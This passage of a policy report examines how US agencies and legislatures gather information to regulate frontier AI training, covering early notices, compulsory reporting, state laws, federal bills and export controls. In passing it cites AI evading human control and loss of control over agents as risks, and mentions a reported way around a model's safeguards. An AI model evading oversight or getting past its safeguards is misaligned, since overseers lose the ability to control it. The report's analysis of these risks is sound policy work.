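Supporters of early notices can cite this finding, because a public notice lets a university laboratory or an advocacy group join the discussion when it matters. But all 19 rules Yackee studied began with an ANPRM, and private lobbying still made a difference. An agency that published a notice on frontier training would also need to keep a public log of its meetings with developers. Otherwise the agency might receive formal positions through the notice while the real discussion took place in private.

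### When ACUS advises asking early

ACUS adopted Recommendation 2021-3 in June 2021, partly on the basis of this study. The recommendation lists 11 factors for an agency to weigh when deciding whether to consult early, rather than calling for early consultation on everything. Most of the factors favor asking about frontier training, because the conduct is new, the agency has little experience with it, the options involve specialized technical knowledge, the costs and benefits could be large, and almost any choice will be controversial.

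A question is most likely to be ruled out because the statute leaves the agency no discretion over it. If Congress has already fixed the threshold at 10^26 operations, there is no point in asking where it should be, though the agency could still ask how to count the operations. ACUS also tells agencies to consider their deadlines and any harm that waiting might cause, which could be decisive in a field moving this fast.

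ACUS says early consultation is unlikely to help in some cases, for example when the alternatives are obvious or the subject is so obscure that the public could add little. An agency short of staff may want to save it for its most important rules. Carrigan and Shapiro likewise advise against requiring it for every rule, because officials would come to treat it as a formality. They add that companies may speak less freely if they expect the agency to publish what they say.

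Some officials said that statutes left them little choice between alternatives, but the researchers suspected that agencies sometimes read their powers too narrowly, to be safe in court. ACUS therefore recommends that an agency consider publishing reasonable alternatives it has heard about, even if it believes its statute forbids them, and explaining why it believes this. An agency that can only require reports could follow this advice by asking about licensing too, since Congress could act on the answers even though the agency could not.

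The ACUS recommendation leaves the choice of method to the agency. It lists advance notices and requests for information alongside meetings, focus groups and online forums, and advises an agency that is unsure which will work to try several. ACUS also suggests writing separate materials for people without technical knowledge and explaining how a rule might affect them. For a notice on AI training, that would mean writing one version for engineers and another that a nurse or a teacher could answer.

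### The Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology

The Treasury Department's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies is the most useful precedent, because it went through every stage and ended with compute thresholds for AI. In August 2023, President Biden ordered the department to prohibit the most dangerous American investments in Chinese companies working on semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and to require investors to report others. The department issued an advance notice the same day, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023).

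The President had already decided to have a rule, so the notice was about what the rule should cover. For AI, the Treasury planned to decide this mainly by a system's intended use. It was considering a reporting requirement for investments related to systems with specified end uses and a prohibition in certain other cases.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury attached its numbered questions to draft definitions, which made the questions easier to answer. For example, after setting out which foreign companies it might cover, it asked how investors would check whether a company was covered, and what they would do if they could not get the information or doubted it. It also asked commenters for data and for the costs and benefits of their recommendations. Comments were due by September 28, about seven weeks after the notice came out.

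Sixty letters arrived, many from business associations. Most commenters wanted clearer definitions, consistency with other government programs and a narrow rule that would do little harm to American competitiveness. Some said the AI definitions under consideration for the prohibition could unnecessarily cover civilian systems. Others recommended adding frontier models, defined by technical parameters.

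The U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) published its proposal under the same title on July 5, 2024. The proposal kept the tests based on end use and added one based on training computation, listing several possible levels of computation for commenters to compare. Commenters sent more than 40 letters. The final rule came out on November 15, 2024, and Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule* gives the levels the department chose.

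| Investment in a company developing | Options proposed in July 2024 (operations) | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system whose investors must report | 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 | More than 10^23 |
| An AI system in which investment is prohibited | 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 | More than 10^25 |
| A system trained mainly on biological sequence data, in which investment is prohibited | 10^23 or 10^24 | More than 10^24 |

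The Treasury chose the lowest option for reporting, the middle one for the general prohibition and the higher one for biological models. According to the National Law Review, it also clarified that a company is not a developer merely because it customizes someone else's model for its own internal, non-commercial use.

The rule took effect on January 2, 2025. In December 2025 Congress added outbound investment controls to the annual defense act and gave the Treasury 450 days to issue regulations under the new law. That deadline falls in March 2027, and the 2024 thresholds apply until new regulations replace them.

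The U.S. Department of the Treasury's explanations show that the first round of comments influenced some of the changes between the notice and the proposal. The notice had suggested covering any American who "orders, decides, approves, or otherwise causes" a foreign company to make a forbidden investment. Commenters asked how much involvement that meant, and in the proposal the department limited the provision to people with senior authority who use that authority to direct the investment. Investors had also complained that they could not easily tell when they "should know" that a deal was covered, so the department listed the factors it would consider in judging whether they had made a reasonable inquiry. Some commenters objected to covering foreigners who were only passing through the United States, but the department kept that wording because it came from the President's order.

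The compute test is harder to attribute to the first round of comments. The department mentioned the commenters' recommendation when it introduced the test, so that round probably helped. But about a month after comments closed, Executive Order 14110 set its own thresholds for general and biological models, and officials writing the Treasury's proposal would have known about them anyway. The dangers the department cited to justify a compute threshold, including help with biological weapons and the evasion of human control, also closely resemble those in the order.

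The notice had even less influence on the final numbers. The Treasury first put compute levels for AI systems up for comment in the proposal and chose among them after the second round. An agency that had skipped the notice could have offered the same options. The first round may have raised the idea of a compute test early enough for the Treasury to propose it with figures, so that nobody could later say it had come as a surprise.

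The two rounds also differed in how the department handled confidential information. At the notice stage, commenters could submit a confidential version of their letter along with a public one. At the proposal stage, the department warned that it would publish everything, including any confidential business information. A company with sensitive figures therefore had a reason to send them early. The law did not require the department to treat the two rounds differently, but an agency asking about frontier training could do the same.

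The rule is a limited model for AI regulation because its duties fall on investors. The Treasury therefore had no need to find out what a training run costs or how a developer tests a model. The case shows that an early notice can improve definitions, but it provides little evidence that frontier developers would reveal their costs.

### New York's ten-day preview

New York State can consult early more quickly by publishing a draft rule before the official proposal. Its Department of Financial Services, which also oversees frontier developers under the state's AI law, did this on February 23, 2026, when it posted draft rules for buy-now-pay-later loans. PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations* (2026) reports that comments on the draft were due by March 5, and that a 60-day comment period would follow once the department formally proposed the rules.

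The formal proposal came on July 15. A comparison by the law firm Mayer Brown, published by Mondaq (2026), lists the main differences. The department:

- stopped using the federal definition of a finance charge as an example of interest under the state's 16 percent cap, and relied on New York banking law alone
- dropped a requirement to send statements at least 14 days before a payment is due, and instead told lenders to send them promptly after the previous cycle ends and at least seven days before the due date
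- simplified the notice that a lender must give before charging a late fee, setting a minimum of seven days whatever the length of the billing cycle
- removed its rules on asking customers for tips
- exempted home purchase mortgages, which the law probably did not cover anyway
- adjusted its limits on late fees and its capital and bond requirements for licensed lenders
- set detailed rules for dividing a payment among several loans
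- required lenders to provide a "reasonably accessible interface" where customers can see what they owe, prepay and choose which loans to pay.

Lenders would have had good reason to ask for several of these changes, but Mondaq does not attribute any of them to the comments. The department's own lawyers could have noticed the conflict between state and federal definitions of interest. The interface requirement is a substantial new duty, and lenders could not discuss it in the first round because it was not in the draft.

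A draft text and a list of questions serve different purposes. Lenders who saw the 14-day requirement in writing could say exactly why it would or would not work with their billing systems. But readers also take a full draft as a sign that the main decisions have been made, which is the problem early consultation is supposed to avoid. If the department used this method for AI rules, it would probably learn more about filing dates than about whether computation is the right measure. Ten days would probably be enough for a developer with a large legal team but too short for an academic who had to gather data first.

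### Questions for a notice on frontier training

A notice is more useful if the agency knows how the answers would change the rule. Asking "What are the risks of frontier AI?" would produce thousands of pages and might not affect any provision. Each of the nine questions below informs a decision that an agency would face in drafting a rule. Most are for developers, but other people could answer several.

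1. How much computation do you expect to use in each large training run that you will start in the next two years, and how far were your recent runs from their planned totals? The forecasts would show how many runs each possible threshold would cover. If totals often end up well above the plan, the agency could not rely on plans alone, and might require notice from any run expected to come within, say, 20 percent of the threshold.

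2. Which operations do you count in those totals? How much computation goes into reinforcement learning, into producing training text with another model, and into failed attempts? The agency needs this to write its counting rule. Without one, two developers could train nearly identical models and report totals on opposite sides of 10^26.

3. What did it cost to test your most recent model for dangerous capabilities, and how much of that would you have to spend again on the next one? If most of the money went into building tests that a developer can reuse, the agency could require testing for every covered run. If the full cost recurs each time, it might require the complete set only when a run is several times larger than the developer's last one.

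4. How many staff hours would you need to prepare a short report before a run begins, and how many to update it? The answer bears on whether to require one report per run or regular updates. The agency would also need an estimate of hours when it asked OMB to approve a compulsory form.

5. What would it cost, and how long would it take, to protect a model's parameters from theft by a criminal group? What about a foreign intelligence service? These figures would help the agency set the level of security and the date by which companies must reach it. If the second figure is many times the first, the agency might reserve the stricter standard for the most capable models.

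6. At which points in a run do you already save a copy of the model and test it, and what would it cost to stop there for a day or a week? This would affect whether the agency requires tests during training and whether the developer must wait for the results. Suppose that chips rent for $2 an hour. Stopping the 50,000-chip run in the first section for a week would leave about $17 million worth of computing idle, or nearly 12 percent of the computing cost of the 60-day run. The loss would be much smaller if the developer could use the chips for other work in the meantime, so the agency should ask about that too.

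7. How long do your employees use a new model before you release it, and for what kinds of work? The answer would determine when duties should begin. If staff typically use a model for months to help design its successor, a rule that applies only from the release date would miss that whole period.

8. Which models would a compute threshold miss that another measure would catch? The U.S. Department of the Treasury asked something similar in its 2024 proposal. It was interested in specialized models that need less computation because their training data are very good, in models that a user can retrain to remove safety features, and in techniques that improve a model's performance, such as having it reason in steps. Each points to a different remedy. An agency could set lower thresholds for certain kinds of data, as the Treasury did for biological sequences. For models that improve after training,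 it could require a new assessment whenever their measured capabilities rise by a stated amount.

9. What can a data-center operator confirm about a customer's training run without seeing the customer's data or code? If operators can confirm the number of chips and the length of the run, the agency could ask them for reports to check against the developer's own. If they cannot, it would need another check, such as an independent auditor.

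To stay within OMB's paperwork exemption, the agency should say that every question is optional. It should accept ranges as well as exact figures and ask how commenters arrived at each cost estimate, since a company that expects a rule has an interest in making it look expensive. Model-testing firms could independently answer the third question, and security contractors the fifth, so that the agency could compare their answers with the developers' figures.

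## The case for requiring reports instead of inviting comments

A developer could leave all nine of those questions blank, or answer the ones that make a rule look expensive and skip the one about how its staff use unreleased models. Supporters of compulsory reports see this as the main defect of a notice. Only a few companies know how large their next training runs will be and what their safety tests have found, and supporters think a government that needs those facts should demand them by law.

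A company may keep quiet even if it favors regulation, because describing its plans candidly helps rivals that disclose nothing, and its figures may end up supporting a rule it dislikes. A legal duty to report deals with the competitive disadvantage, because every developer above the threshold has to report the same things. The company's figures may still support a rule it dislikes, but silence becomes unlawful and false answers usually carry penalties.

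Voluntary disclosure looks weakest on the use of AI systems to do AI research. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy center at Georgetown University, the evidence on this depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" such research. The version of its recommendations in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* adds that companies are not required to disclose most of the relevant information, so they release it in a limited way or not at all.

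Some developers accept the argument. OpenAI has published figures on how AI agents contribute to its research, and believes the law should require it and other companies to track this publicly. It called its measurements preliminary. As long as each company chooses its own measure, an agency can't usefully compare their figures.

In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Bullock (2024) similarly complains that developers' promises to share safety information with the government oblige them to share only what they want, when they want. He also thinks that collecting reports regularly would teach an agency's staff which information matters, and that they would need this experience before running any more ambitious system of regulation.

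### The Commerce Department's survey and proposal

The federal government has tried once to compel reports on frontier training. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly capable models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The department delegated the work to BIS, its export control bureau.

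The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President direct parts of industry for the national defense. Section 705 allows him to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and take sworn testimony. BIS has mostly used it for one-time surveys of industries that supply the military, including a 1994 survey about artificial intelligence.

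On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) calls this a pilot. The bureau then went straight to a full proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11 with a 30-day comment period. BIS had less to ask by then than most agencies entering a new field, because it had the survey answers and the executive order had already specified much of what companies would report.

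Either of two activities would have triggered the duty to report:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or possessing a computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second for AI training, and with machines networked at more than 300 gigabits a second.

With chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second, the cluster threshold is 100,000 chips. The 50,000-chip cluster in the first section would therefore have fallen below it, though its 60-day run would have crossed the other threshold. A cluster at the threshold, working at 40 percent of its peak speed, could finish a 10^26 run in about 29 days. Under the cluster test, BIS would have learned about such clusters before their owners had decided what to train on them.

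The proposal also settled some of the questions a notice might have raised about how to count training operations. Training included later phases such as reinforcement learning, and a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations.

Reporting would have worked as follows:

1. By the 15th of January, April, July and October, a company that was carrying out a covered activity, or planned one in the next six months, would notify BIS by email.
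2. BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions had to cover its training activities, who owned and held the model's parameters, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behavior. BIS could add others about safety, reliability or national security.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an inadequate response and seven days to answer follow-up questions, though it could ask for longer on the latter.
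4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

The six-month look-ahead was the most useful part for a regulator of training because it could reveal a run before it began. But the look-ahead depended on companies planning ahead. Suppose a developer filed on April 15, decided on May 1 to train a new model, and ran the training from May 10 to July 9. BIS would first hear of the run on July 15, after it had finished, and might wait another month for details.

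BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 companies. That range is strange for an agency that had just compelled the industry to answer a survey, though BIS may have been protecting what it had learned. The proposal gave none of the survey's results, and it cited a public tracker from the research group Epoch AI for its claim that the threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use. The survey may have improved the officials' thinking, but commenters had no results from it to check.

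### The comments and the end of the proposal

BIS especially wanted comments on the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it called extremely sensitive. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the answers. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it solely to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. Neither company objected to compulsory reporting itself.

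*Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, a comment from the think tank IAPS, pointed out that quarterly reports could miss sudden breakthroughs. It recommended that BIS be able to request reports at other times, and that it open a voluntary channel for company staff and outsiders. It also recommended that BIS develop reporting standards with a wider group and share urgent safety information with other bodies.

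The developers mostly asked BIS to adjust a design it had already chosen, which fits what officials told Carrigan and Shapiro about comments at this stage. But the companies may have had little to complain about, since they had already committed to sharing similar information voluntarily.

Bullock expected BIS to finish some version of the rule unless the next administration changed course. President Trump then revoked the executive order, and as of December 2026 BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule. The quarterly reports never began. The revocation did not alter section 705, so a president could order a new attempt if the act were in force at the time. Congress has to renew most of the act periodically.

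### What California, New York and Illinois require

State legislatures have since created reporting duties of their own, which do not depend on a president's order.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incidents pose an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

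New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state opened its registration portal in November 2026. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and to summarize the risks from internal use every quarter. The state will at least learn from registration which companies it is regulating.

Illinois has enacted a third law, SB 315. The summary of the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois will therefore also receive incident reports, but that list does not include advance notice of a training run.

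Suppose that in December a large developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. It trains the model from February to May, uses it internally from June and releases it in November. The BIS rule would have required a notice by January 15, before the run started. California's law would cover the company once the run started, if it did not already, but would not require the company to announce the run. The state might first learn about the model from a summary of internal risks that summer, and the public from the release report in November. Neither document has to give the number of operations, the cost of the run or the points at which the company paused to test.

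New York's quarterly summaries leave the same gap before June. A reportable incident during training could alert either state earlier, but a run that went smoothly would produce no incident report. The state laws therefore provide much information about release, some about internal use, and little about training while it is happening.

CSET notes that the early transparency mandates do not focus on indicators of how far AI systems have taken over research. A developer could file an accurate summary of catastrophic risk without saying what share of its experiments AI agents had run.

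### The federal proposals of autumn 2026

Congress has considered several ways to fill these gaps. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July with Lori Trahan and other cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of all three states.

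By November Trahan was reworking the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her new version would override only less strict state laws and would expand incident reporting. It would also add disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

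Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the bill's main duties: developers would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and would have to tell the department within 72 hours about any imminent risk listed in the bill. This would give the government a source of inside information besides the company itself. However, the law firm's summary includes no requirement that would give the department notice of a planned training run.

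The draft had a mixed reception. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Bullock calls it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Much of the criticism concerned overriding state law. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that common federal standards make sense for incident reporting and public disclosure of testing, and that the company would revise the language on state powers. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the draft was not the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had made a condition of overriding the states. Overriding state law would also leave governments knowing less than they do now if it displaced the states' internal-use summaries without replacing them.

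Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the most detailed plan for reporting on AI research. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) set out the mechanics in August, and DiMolfetta covered the group's October framework on AI used to build AI. The plan would cover developers that have begun a 10^26-operation training run and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report each quarter and within four business days of discovering a material change, a schedule modeled on public companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

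ARI wants the reports to rest on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power a developer devotes to autonomous AI work in each of several research categories, and the share of that work's outputs that a person examines. Developers could supplement these figures with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI systems replaced. The filings would be confidential, with public summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI would penalize knowingly false statements, protect companies that correct honest mistakes, and never punish a developer merely for disclosing something true.

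That last protection partly addresses the second worry at the start of this section. A company's figures could still contribute to a stricter rule, because ARI wants the findings to inform later safety standards.

Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026) reports on a September Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes an October plan from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, under which developers would disclose material safety risks and report incidents such as loss of control over an AI agent. Both parties show interest in such duties, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the scope and timing of any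 law uncertain.

### Authority, leaks and burden

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, argued in its comment to BIS that the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute, and that the government should not use it in ordinary times for purposes not directly related to defense production. President George H. W. Bush raised a similar objection in 1992, when he complained that using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on American business.

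Bullock replies that the act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, and that nothing in it forbids a continuing survey. Presidents of both parties have used the act for other purposes, including supplying California with natural gas during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. He is probably right that the text favors BIS. But past surveys were limited in time, and this one would have run indefinitely and let BIS change its questions. A court that no longer defers to agencies might have wanted a closer link between safety testing and military supply. No court had to decide, and a reporting duty enacted by Congress would avoid the problem.

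Leaks are a more serious objection. The BIS files would have held several rival companies' training plans, the locations of their clusters and the measures protecting their models. A foreign intelligence service would want that collection more than any single company's records. The act prohibits publication unless the President finds that withholding the information is contrary to the national defense, and the confidentiality laws described earlier add other protections, but these laws do not stop hackers. The best reply is to collect less information. For instance, a regulator may need to know that an independent expert has tested a company's defenses but not need a description of them.

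The cost of filing is a weak objection for companies this large. At $2 per chip-hour, the 60-day run in the first section would cost $144 million in computing. If staff time cost $200 an hour, 330 hours of reporting would cost $66,000, or less than 0.05 percent of that. BIS estimated the 330 hours before it had written the questions, so the real cost could have been several times higher, but it would still have been small. Duplicate reporting is a more reasonable complaint, since a developer may have to describe one incident to several states on different deadlines. ARI proposes letting a federal filing satisfy a state duty if it covers the same conduct and protects the public at least as well.

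### What reports leave out

BIS could order a developer to report how many operations its last training run used. The company has the records, and an auditor could check them. Whether reporting should begin at 10^25 or 10^26 operations is a matter of judgment, on which a university laboratory or a state emergency office might have a useful opinion, but neither would receive the order.

Of the nine questions in the previous section, those about recent computation totals, past testing costs and the length of internal use suit a compulsory report. The question about which models a threshold would miss suits a notice inviting comments, because the best answer may come from someone who trains smaller models and would never have to file a report. Neither method works well for forecasts of what a rule would cost. The law can make a company state what it spent on testing last year, but even under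 oath the company can only guess at the cost of a rule that does not yet exist.

Reports also tend to reflect the assumptions behind the reporting requirement. If an agency collects information only from developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, it will learn a great deal about those developers but little about whether it chose the right group. BIS's freedom to add questions would have helped only where its staff already suspected something. The channel IAPS proposed for employees and outsiders would have helped more, though it is effectively a way of inviting comments alongside the compulsory reports.

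The two methods can come in either order. BIS compelled answers first and asked for opinions on its design eight months later. Obernolte and Trahan did roughly the opposite. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft that included incident reporting by large developers. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says they intended the draft to "solicit feedback" before they introduced a bill.

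ARI's plan would also need both methods. The statute would set the broad categories of disclosure, and an agency would set the measurement rules and filing deadlines. The agency would have to decide, for example, whether an experiment that a person designed and an AI agent carried out counts as autonomous work. It could not rely on the quarterly filings to decide this, because developers would need the definition to complete the first one.

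## The case for acting without a public notice

Some people think officials should act on frontier AI without asking the public first, for reasons of urgency and secrecy. Public notices and compulsory reports both take months to set up, and they show everyone, including criminals and foreign governments, what an agency is worried about.

The argument from urgency is that a dangerous model can reach millions of users within days of release, well before a 30-day comment period would end. A notice also warns the people a rule would target. If the Commerce Department asked whether to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, those companies could sign long contracts before a rule came out. Courts accepted a similar argument in the 1970s, when the government froze prices without notice so that sellers could not raise them first.

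One argument for acting without a public notice is secrecy, since officials may know about a danger only from intelligence or classified tests. A notice explaining how users get around a model's safeguards would teach other people to do it, but leaving that out might make the notice too vague for people to comment on.

### Legal routes around notice and comment

Pre-rule notices are nearly always optional, but to skip the NPRM as well, an agency needs either an exemption or an arrangement that is not a rule.

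Under the APA, an agency can omit the proposal if it has "good cause" to find that taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must give its reasons in the rule, and courts read the exemption narrowly. After the September 11 attacks, federal agencies skipped prior comment when they made rules that let them revoke the certificates of foreign pilots they considered security threats. The D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004). In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court struck down an interim rule that let an engine maker pay a penalty and keep selling engines that exceeded an emission limit, because rescuing one company from its own decisions was not an emergency. An agency would have a strong claim to good cause if it had just learned that a particular model could disable power stations, but a weak one if it relied on a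 general belief that AI moves fast, because officials have held that belief for years.

The APA also exempts rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function". Some courts have wanted evidence that a public process would clearly damage foreign relations. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across US borders are a foreign affairs function. Courts do not have to accept that declaration, which would support a rule on sending models abroad much more than a rule on a training run in Texas.

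The exemption for export controls is broader. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Commerce Department's export controls from the APA's rulemaking procedures and judicial review provisions. BIS can therefore issue a rule without first proposing it, even when there is no emergency. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, notifying it that certain exports now require a license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chip sales to particular Chinese customers, and that the government does not publish them.

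This exemption covers only exports. A rule requiring safety tests during a domestic training run would need authority from another statute, with its own procedures. The Defense Production Act, the basis of the department's 2024 reporting proposal, normally requires at least 30 days for comments. An agency can waive this requirement temporarily in urgent circumstances.

Finally, the government can agree on voluntary terms with companies. Nobody has to comply, so there is no binding rule for the APA to govern. Officials can start within days and keep the terms private.

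### The AI Diffusion rule

BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as an interim final rule on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and it took effect the same day. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips, with an exception for companies based in 18 places, including the United States, Japan and much of western Europe.

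BIS capped the chips that most other countries could import through 2027 at 790 million units of "total processing performance" per country. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the cap allowed a country about 49,000 of them. That is roughly the number of chips in the first section's cluster, which could finish a 10^26-operation run in 60 days.

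The rule also controlled the export of model weights (a model's parameters) if developers had trained the model with at least 10^26 operations and had not published the weights. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one.

Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until May 15, 2025, which was also the deadline for comments, so a company that found a defect in the caps would have had to obey them before BIS could fix it. BIS could have spent those four months taking comments on a proposal, but that would have left the final decision to the next administration. BIS may also have feared that buyers would stockpile chips, though the delay gave them some chance to do that.

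On May 13, two days before both deadlines, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime and did not say what would replace it. The formal rescission came 18 months later. BIS had added the text to its regulations before the inauguration by issuing an interim rule, but the rule's main requirements never applied to anyone. A new administration could have abandoned an ordinary proposal even more easily, so taking comments first would probably not have saved the rule.

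The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was hearing from industry during this period without issuing a public notice. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), another interim rule from the same week, was a response to "requests from the public" for clearer procedures. Companies that had not made such requests could comment only after the rule was published.

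### The rule on renting chips abroad

The replacement came on November 16, 2026, again as an interim final rule. Since October 2023, BIS had barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, so Chinese companies that could not buy the chips appeared free to rent time on them in places such as Malaysia.

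The new rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this threshold to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The threshold also equals 750 of the slower chips in the example above, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 40 percent of peak speed. The rule therefore affects customers using far too little computing power to train a frontier model quickly.

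The rule took effect on November 19, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warned that chip designers based in Israel and some other countries would face immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

Commerce justified the rule by citing rapid advances in cloud computing, which let foreign companies use American chips without importing them. That is a good reason for a rule but a weaker one for skipping the proposal stage, because the House had passed a bill on the same subject in January 2026, giving Chinese companies ten months' warning. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to a controversy over Nvidia's chief executive.

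Taking public comments before issuing the rule might have exposed a problem with BIS's legal authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported the House bill, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute. It now maintains that the 2023 rule prohibited the rentals all along. Companies that dispute this must do so while already subject to the new rule, and some may face questions about past contracts.

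### The June order

The government's main effort on frontier models in 2026 was an executive order rather than a rule. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a reduced version in private on June 2, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

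White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create two things. One was a classified set of tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework, designed with developers, under which a company could:

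- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners
- help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen their defenses.

The order also states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

Trump said he favored a voluntary approach because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order promises to work closely with industry to get the best and most secure technology to users quickly. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House contrasted its work "hand-in-hand with American industry" with what it called President Biden's top-down approach. BGR, a lobbying firm, called the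 voluntary framework "a workable starting point" even for people who disliked the 30-day window.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a security reason: early access lets agencies probe a model for offensive and defensive uses before the public has it. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Outside experts could have helped to judge whether the definition and the 30-day period were adequate.

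### The export controls on Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, ten days after the order, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring it to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said that other public models could do the same and that defenders used them for this every day. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted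 a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

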